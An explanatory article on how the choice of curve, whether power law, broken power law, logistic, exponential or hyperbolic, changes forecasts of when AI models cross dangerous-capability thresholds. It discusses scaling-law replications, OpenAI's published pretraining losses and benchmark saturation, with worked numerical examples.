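# How the choice of functional form shapes forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

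## How a trend line becomes a forecast of a dangerous capability

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will first be able to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Many forecasters plot past test results against time, fit a curve to them and extend it until it crosses a level that counts as dangerous. The curve's functional form is the type of equation used, which the forecaster chooses before fitting it to the data. Several types can fit the same results about equally well but give crossing dates that are years apart, and some never reach the dangerous level.

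### What counts as dangerous, and why anyone wants a date

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. One element the policies share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer would need new protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for AI capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems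 and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. For AI research, Critical means full automation. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, that dangerous capabilities may arrive before general human-level AI and can matter before wide release. The relevant date is therefore when the first capable model exists, probably inside the company that trained it.

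Developers want warning of dangerous capabilities because protections take time to build. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of testing had left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and described several weeks of delay to parts of its development and release while staff strengthened the safeguards. A good forecast would have let staff do more of that work beforehand. Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations", tests that it means to run often enough to get notice before a model reaches a threshold. How often it needs to run them depends on the pace of progress, and estimates of that pace change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI, the UK government's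 AI Security Institute, lowered its estimate of the doubling time for one measure of cyber ability from 8 months to 4.7.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies of this kind served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. If a company makes its estimate by extending a trend, its choice of curve is one of the assumptions it must justify.

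### Four choices behind a date

A forecaster who works this way makes four choices:

1. a measure of ability;
2. an input to plot it against, usually release date or training compute (the total computation that goes into training a model);
3. a curve to fit to the points and extend;
4. a level on the measure that counts as dangerous.

The forecast date is wherever the extended curve crosses the level.

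According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that models complete half the time. The best models it tested managed about three hours. To turn this into a forecast, suppose that the dangerous level is 192 hours, somewhat more than a working month and six doublings away. Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019, at which rate models would reach that level in almost five years. For the period since 2024, it estimates 5.7 months, which shortens the forecast to under three years. Both calculations use the same measure, dangerous level and type of curve, and differ only in the period of data used for the fit.

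### The measure

Few measures track dangerous capabilities directly, so forecasters often use measures of general ability instead. This can work because a system that writes better code might also be better at writing code to replicate itself (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*).

Pretraining loss is the measure closest to the training process. A base model, which is a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant, learns by predicting the next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over text it has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent. Researchers can measure loss on models of every size, and it tends to change smoothly, so it suits curve fitting. But its link to harm is weak, because nobody knows the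 loss at which a model becomes able to run a cyberattack.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, Sarma and colleagues report that scores rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, close to the expert level of roughly 90 percent. A benchmark can target a particular danger, and anyone can understand the result. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, and leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, meaning they become too easy to distinguish the best models. Scores also rise when questions leak into training data.

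A latent capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The analyst assumes that each model has a hidden ability and each benchmark has a difficulty. A link function, usually S-shaped, converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The analyst then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed scores. The index has no fixed maximum, because the analyst can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. It also has no natural unit, so the size of a point depends on the scale the analyst chooses. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI.

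A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, such as 50 or 80 percent. METR estimates it from models' success rates on tasks of known human duration. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon METR measured doubled about every seven months. Human working time is meaningful outside the test and has no upper limit. But a horizon measured on software work may not carry over to work in a biology laboratory, even when the tasks take people equally long.

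### The input

Plotting capability against release date combines the effects of bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms, and extending the trend assumes that their combined pace holds. Plotting it against training compute isolates one of these causes, but the curve then gives an amount of compute, and the forecaster needs a second forecast, of compute growth, to turn that into a date. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At those rates, a capability that needs a thousand times today's compute is between 3.9 and 5 years away, a range that excludes uncertainty about the curve itself.

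### The curve

Five families of functional forms are common in this field. In the formulas, y is the measure, x is an input such as compute, t is time, and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

- Power law: y = a·x^(−b). Multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With b = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The graph is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, so that equal steps along them stand for equal multiplications. A measure that rises with its input has a positive exponent.
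- Broken power law: y = a·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f). Two power-law stretches meet in a smooth bend near x = d. On logarithmic axes the slope goes from −b to −(b + c), and f sets how gradual the change is. More bends need more factors of the same kind.
- Sigmoid, here the logistic curve: y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). Growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at the ceiling K. The inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down, comes at t = m, when y is half of K.
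- Exponential: y = a·2^(t/d). The measure doubles every d months, indefinitely. With a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, the graph is a straight line.
- Hyperbolic: y = a / (T − t)^k. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and y becomes infinite at the date T. No real quantity does that, so T is at best a date by which the equation must have stopped applying. Any growth with a shrinking doubling time is superexponential; the hyperbolic curve is the extreme case.

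### The dangerous level

Policies describe danger in words, so someone has to translate those words into a number on the chosen scale. The number may match the description only loosely. When OpenAI assessed Astra, for example, no single score marked the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system before reaching its verdict.

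Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for automated research differently. One way to meet it is for AI to progress as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speedup. To judge whether this has happened, the company needs a baseline curve for what progress would otherwise have been. The curve's functional form therefore affects the judgment of whether the threshold has been met, as well as the forecast.

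### Noise, fitted numbers and the equation itself

Measurement noise is the most familiar source of doubt. Because of chance, a model that solves half of all tasks of some kind will usually score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent on a random sample of 100 of them.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about an equation's fitted values, assuming the equation is right. For example, if growth is exponential and the data are consistent with a doubling time of 5 to 7 months, a level ten doublings away will be reached in 50 to 70 months.

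Model-selection uncertainty is doubt about which equation is right. Growth may be exponential, the early part of a sigmoid, or hyperbolic and about to rise above the trend line.

The shaded band on a typical chart covers noise and parameter uncertainty but not model-selection uncertainty. To make the band, analysts fit one type of curve, such as an exponential. They then create many altered copies of the data by drawing points from it at random, with repeats, and fit an exponential to each copy. The band holds the middle 95 percent of the resulting curves. Because they are all exponentials, a sigmoid that matches the data just as well gets no weight. Bands calculated from textbook formulas have the same limit, since those formulas also assume that the chosen equation is correct. AISI calls the exponential it fits to its results "an imperfect model" and says it is neither a prediction nor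 a fixed law.

More testing reduces noise, and a longer record narrows the uncertainty in each equation's fitted parameters. But both may still not be enough to choose between equations until the record reaches a range where their curves visibly separate.

### Why distance matters

All curves that fit the data well have roughly the same values within the range of the data, because the observations constrain them. Beyond the last observation, only the equation determines where a curve goes, and a danger threshold almost always lies in that region.

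In an invented example, a time horizon grows from 1 minute to 64 minutes in three years. An exponential, a hyperbolic curve, a power law in time and a logistic curve can all pass exactly through both end points. Halfway through the period, roughly where the curves differ most, their values lie between 6.5 and 10 minutes, a gap that noise could easily hide. The table gives, for each curve, the time from the last data point to each of three possible thresholds.

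| Curve | 4.3 hours (4 times the last value) | 17 hours (16 times) | 1,092 hours (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, infinite after 6 years | 9 months | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| Exponential, doubling every 6 months | 12 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Power law, counting time from 9 years before the last point | 16 months | 2.8 years | 8.7 years |
| Logistic, ceiling at 640 minutes | 15 months | never | never |

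The choice of curve hardly matters for the nearest threshold, because all four dates fall within about seven months of one another. For the farthest threshold, the hyperbolic curve and the power law give dates almost six years apart, and the logistic curve gives no date. A broken power law could produce nearly any of these answers, because the data can't show a bend that comes after the last point.

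Published forecasts show the same spread. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues calculated that AI agents would handle week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if METR's seven-month doubling held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent speed-up persisted.

Some thresholds are so far beyond current models that there is hardly a trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that models already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks they cannot do at all. Where every model scores near zero, a straight line through the scores may put success decades or centuries away, and benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in straight lines. In one of Erdil's examples, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had come towards human-level ability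 in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or longer. For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the computing resources that the human brain needs. This method is also very uncertain, because Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in such assumptions can shift a forecast by decades.

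## Power laws and broken power laws for training loss

Pretraining loss has one of the longest histories of curve fitting among measures of AI progress. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1994, when Cortes and colleagues described a neural network's test error as a power law in the amount of training data, plus a constant. Researchers call equations of this kind scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats them mainly as a way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. A company trains small, cheap models, fits a curve to the results and uses it to plan an expensive one. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities extend the same curves much further to estimate when those capabilities will arrive.

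### The equation and its floor

The standard equation has two inputs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, meaning the internal weights that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on.
- A and a describe the penalty for having a finite model: A sets its size, and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
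- B and b do the same for the penalty for having finite training data.
- E is the irreducible floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

The floor, E, exists because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my name is", even the best possible model can't reliably predict which name comes next. Nobody can measure E directly, so researchers infer it from how the curve flattens, usually using models whose loss is still well above it.

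Increasing one input reduces only its own penalty. With a = 0.34, doubling N removes about a fifth of the term A/N^a and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Training compute C is roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget has a best split between model size N and data D. Minimising the loss gives N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). With that split, the loss depends only on compute and becomes L = E + K/C^c, where K is a constant and c = ab/(a+b).

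The assumed floor strongly affects predictions made by extending this curve. In a hypothetical example, a company's smallest model has a loss of 3.0 and its largest, trained with 100 times the compute, has a loss of 2.5. Three analysts each assume a different floor and draw a curve exactly through both points.

| Assumed floor E | Fitted exponent c | Loss at a tenth of the largest run's compute | Loss at 100 times the largest run | Loss at 10,000 times | Compute needed for a loss of 2.0 |
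|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 2.74 | 2.08 | 1.74 | 280 times the largest run |
| 1 | 0.062 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 1.84 | 660 times |
| 2 | 0.151 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 2.13 | never |

The curves differ by at most about 0.03 between the two measured points, and slightly better tuning of one training run could produce a gap that large. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss reaches 2.0 in 3.5 years with no floor and in 4 years with a floor of 1, but never reaches it with a floor of 2. The fitted exponent also rises with the floor, so the analyst who assumes the highest floor reports the fastest approach to it. An exponent reported without its floor is therefore of little use for predicting where the curve goes.

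### How similar experiments gave different laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. Their formulas set no minimum loss. When compute was split optimally between model size and training data, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050), or 11 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. The team knew that this couldn't continue indefinitely. Extended far enough, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two laws crossed at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the team warned that these values were highly uncertain.

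"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised companies to spend most new compute on bigger models. It estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute called for a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

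Two years later, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. They estimated that model size and training data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, and did better on most benchmarks.

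Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, which is normally lowered towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so short runs looked worse than they needed to. Pearce and Song (2024) instead attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result, then removed the gap by counting the compute of the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. They found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential. Changes in counting and tuning therefore moved the exponent relating optimal model size to compute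 from 0.73 to about 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways, and the results disagreed. A direct fit of L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b favoured a model of about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while the other two methods favoured well over 60 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data from a published figure and refitted the equation. They found that the original constants matched the recovered points poorly and that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. They estimated that intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

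The table sets out both versions, with the losses that each one implies.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a | 406 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.35 |
| B and b | 411 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.37 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times as many of each | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original constants and the refit predict nearly the same loss at Chinchilla's size. With a hundred times the compute, the original constants give a loss just below 1.82. Under the refit, no amount of scaling reaches that loss. The refit agrees with the rest of the Hoffmann paper, since it gives an optimal model size of about 73 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

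The replication used the same equation and nearly the same data as the original. The difference probably came from the fitting routine, which seems to have stopped before it reached the best constants. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method all vary from study to study, and that each can change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it. Of the more than 50 papers they surveyed, 45 used a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Even where everyone accepts the equation, a published error band usually leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choices made in training the models and fitting the curve.

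### Adding breaks

A power law with a floor can only fall ever more slowly. Caballero and colleagues point out that many real scaling curves don't behave this way. Some tasks show almost no progress and then a sudden improvement. In a phenomenon known as double descent, performance gets worse for a while as scale increases and then improves again. Their answer is the broken power law, a form that they borrowed from astrophysics. With a floor E and new letters for some constants, the one-break formula from the first section is:

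y = E + K·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Without the last factor, this is an ordinary power law with a floor, in which c₀ sets the slope on logarithmic axes. When x is far below d, the ratio x/d is tiny and the last factor is almost exactly 1. When x is far above d, the 1 inside the bracket becomes negligible and the factor approaches (x/d)^(−c₁). Multiplying the two power laws adds their exponents, so the slope changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁). This change is gradual unless f is small, which gives a sharp corner. A positive c₁ makes the curve fall faster after the break, and a negative one makes it flatten or even turn upwards.

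Each further break adds its own d, c and f, so a curve with one break has six constants to estimate and a curve with three breaks has twelve. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve. A close fit to past data is therefore no evidence for the formula, and the useful test is how well it predicts points left out of the fit.

They ran that test by fitting the broken power law and four simpler forms to smaller-scale results and scoring each on larger-scale ones. The broken power law extrapolated best on 69 percent of image-classification tasks, compared with 14 percent for the runner-up. On language tasks it was best on 75 percent, and no other form was best on more than 10 percent. The margin was sometimes large. On one task, recognising bird species from ten examples each, the typical error was about 2 percent for the broken power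 law and 9 percent for a plain power law.

These are good results, but they extrapolate over shorter distances than most danger forecasts do. Except where the paper notes otherwise, each test covers the region around a single break in the curve fitted to the smaller-scale points. The paper also shows accurate extrapolation to somewhat more than ten times the largest scale used in a fit. Forecasting a threshold several orders of magnitude away may require extrapolating past breaks that the existing data show no sign of.

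For example, suppose that c₀ = 0.05 and that a sharp break, with f = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.1, lies at 1,000 units of compute. At 100 units, the break has changed the part of the loss above the floor by two parts in ten million, which no experiment could detect. At 10,000 units, that part is 21 percent lower than the old trend predicts. If c₁ were −0.1 instead, it would be 26 percent higher, and the data up to 100 units would again look the same. A gradual break is easier to detect early. With f = 1, the change at 100 units is about 1 percent, which is measurable in principle, but differences in training recipe can easily hide it.

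Breaks and floors are also easy to confuse. A curve that begins to flatten on logarithmic axes may be nearing the loss floor, or it may have passed a break into a shallower stretch that a steeper one could follow. The difference matters greatly for a forecast because the loss can never fall below its floor.

### Several inputs at once

The broken power law has one input. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026) extends it to several inputs that change together, such as model size, data, the number of training and inference steps, and settings like the learning rate.

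The new formula includes a broken power law in the product of several inputs, in which more of one input can shift the point where another input's curve bends. It adds bottleneck terms, each of which depends on a single input and limits performance when that input is scarce. Other terms represent the harm from overfitting (learning the training data too specifically) or from a learning rate set too high. The formula also sets a floor that its predictions cannot go below and, for some measures, a worst possible score, such as that of random guessing. Near the best achievable performance, it reduces to a constant plus one power law per input, the form that Hoffmann's team used and that the 2026 paper traces to Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019).

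The paper shows algebraically that a sum of two power laws is a restricted kind of broken power law, one that can become shallower on logarithmic axes but never steeper. The equation L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b therefore cannot produce an acceleration if N and D grow at steady percentage rates. A forecaster who adopts it rules out that possibility before seeing any data.

In the paper that introduced it, the unified formula extrapolated considerably better than earlier forms, including in a case where several inputs grew tenfold at once. The paper argues that including more of the relevant inputs can only reduce uncertainty about the outcome, which is true for someone who knows the right equation and its constants. But each added input also brings more constants to estimate, and with a limited number of training runs, that can make a long extrapolation worse. Outside forecasters often lack even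 the values of the inputs, because leading companies rarely publish the size of their models or the amount of data behind them.

### Why a law in compute does not give a date

Besides compute growth, a forecaster who wants a date has to predict how much more companies will get out of each unit of compute as their methods improve. One way to write this is:

L(t) = E + K / (C(t)·F(t))^c

Here C(t) is the compute used at time t and F(t) is an efficiency multiplier that rises as researchers find better methods. The same c and E can give very different curves over time.

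Two hypothetical companies both have c = 0.15, constant efficiency and a loss that starts 0.40 above the floor. One multiplies its compute by five every year. The other keeps its compute constant for three years, then raises it to the first company's level all at once.

| Year | Loss above the floor, steady growth | Loss above the floor, delayed growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.400 |
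| 2 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The steady company's annual drop in loss shrinks every year, from 0.086 in the first year to 0.042 in the fourth. The delayed company's progress accelerates sharply in the last year, when its loss falls about six times as much as the steady company's. Both companies' results lie on the same smooth curve when plotted against compute, so the acceleration doesn't reflect a change in the law.

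Efficiency is harder to track than compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure it by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Because the training data varied, Patel and Han compared the models on benchmark questions rather than loss. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models and that the main benefit of new designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

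Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If gains work like this, a forecaster can't predict C and F separately and multiply them, because growth in one changes the other.

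A single company's gain in compute efficiency can be much larger than the annual average. The startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight system, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A curve fitted to other companies' losses and compute would have predicted that Magic needed far more.

### OpenAI's loss record

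On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the first long series of losses from a leading company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, as a measure that companies could share and build safety standards on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with the figures for Chinchilla.

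In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the series, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, as the example of the steady company shows. If the scaling law and training efficiency had stayed the same, an absolute decline seven times as steep would have required compute to grow at least seven times as fast in logarithmic terms. A company whose compute had been growing fivefold a year would have had to increase it at least 78,000-fold a year, so steady growth on an unchanged curve cannot explain the faster decline.

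The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the fit. METR's post now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). With only thirteen points and the bend close to the end, even a formal test for breakpoints would have little data to use.

The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even when the model is just as good. That would make the curve after GPT-4 look flatter than it should, but a tokenizer change in 2024 would not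 by itself explain a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

A more serious objection is that the numbers, even if accurate, may have another explanation. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI quickly fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then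 used computing capacity it had already built up. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

This reading deserves a lot of weight because it needs no new law, it matches the flat stretch before the drop, and the delayed company in the table shows that catching up can produce a bend of about the right size. It also predicts that the steep stretch will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the stretch should continue if the change of pace is lasting, for instance because AI systems now do much of the research.

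Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the drop came from bigger training runs. It would not fully settle the dispute, because both explanations also involve better methods, which would put the new models below the old curve. Settling it would also require knowing when OpenAI's researchers made those improvements, rather than when a large model first used them.

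At METR's recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, while at the rate before 2026 it would take 2.7 years. Averaging over both stretches, as the catch-up reading suggests, gives a decline of about 0.05 a year, so the same drop would take a little over a year. None of these straight lines can hold for long, since the steep one would reach a loss of zero in under five years and real code is never perfectly predictable. Where the lines must bend depends on the floor for OpenAI's test set, which nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki's own post raises for limits based on loss.

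### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR has since added to its post that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

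Anthropic's curve has no long flat stretch and bends less than OpenAI's, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up. But delays at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic. Most likely, OpenAI had a large catch-up in addition to a smaller acceleration that both companies shared, though two short series are weak evidence for this.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write working code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Reinforcement learning accounted for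 much of the gain.

The reverse has also happened. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR show no bend at that time. Three METR researchers offer a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could have risen steadily through both periods.

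## S-shaped curves for benchmark scores

Benchmark scores measure the finished model, including whatever reinforcement learning added, so they come closer than pretraining loss to the abilities that safety policies describe. But a score has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, which rules out some simple curves. Suppose the best score on a hacking test doubles every year, from 10 percent to 20 and then 40. An exponential through these points gives 80 percent a year later and 160 percent the year after that. A straight line also exceeds the limit, though later. If a score of 40 percent rises 15 points a year, it passes 100 percent after four years. Forecasting when models will reach a high score therefore requires a curve that flattens.

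### Floors and ceilings

The usual choice is the logistic curve from the first section, with a floor added:

s(t) = g + (K − g) / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

- s(t) is the score at time t.
- g is the guessing floor, the score that random answers earn. It is 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options.
- K is the ceiling.
- r sets how quickly the score climbs from floor to ceiling.
- m is the date of the inflection point, when the score is halfway between g and K.

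The ceiling is often below 100 percent because benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Forecasters rarely know exactly where the ceiling is, and their predictions of when models will reach a high score depend on it. In an invented example, the best model on a four-option test scored 40 percent two years ago and scores 65 percent today. Two analysts draw logistic curves exactly through both points, one assuming a ceiling of 100 percent and the other 90 percent.

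| Score | Years from today, ceiling 100% | Years from today, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 3.3 | never |

Halfway between the two measurements, the curves differ by half a percentage point, which is less than the noise on most tests. They reach a score of 80 percent four months apart and 88 percent about a year and a half apart.

Fitting the ceiling along with the other constants only sometimes helps. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried this on twelve benchmarks, using a different S-shaped curve and models they trained at Apple. The fit left the ceiling at 100 percent for seven benchmarks and gave believable values between 90 and 95 percent for three. The last two ceilings came out at 78 and 51 percent, which the team thinks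 are probably wrong because its models were still far from a perfect score on both benchmarks. A fit can locate a ceiling reliably only once models score close to it, when there is little left to forecast. Counting the faulty questions in a sample of the benchmark gives a better estimate of the ceiling.

### When the test runs out and when ability levels off

A sigmoid can play two different roles in a forecast, and much of the argument about S-curves comes from confusing them. It can be a link function, which converts ability into a benchmark score. The score then flattens because the test has no more questions for a better model to get right. A sigmoid can also be a growth law, which describes ability itself over time and flattens because AI systems stop improving. A flat score is no evidence for a sigmoid growth law, because a score of 98 percent has little room to rise whether ability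 is increasing steadily, speeding up or standing still.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML the same difficulty of 145.4 points, so a model at that level of ability should score 50 percent on either. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08, so scores on ARC-AGI climb much faster as ability rises. The table applies these constants to Epoch AI's published index values for four leading models. Its percentages are implied by the equation, not measured.

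| Model | Release | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 97% | 79% |

Between o1-mini and GPT-5, ability rose by 13.4 points in 11 months, and the expected ARC-AGI score rose by almost 60 percentage points. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, ability rose slightly faster, by 11.7 points in eight and a half months, but the expected score rose by only about 25 percentage points. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI and assumed that ability grows along the same S-curve as the score would have concluded that progress was coming to an end.

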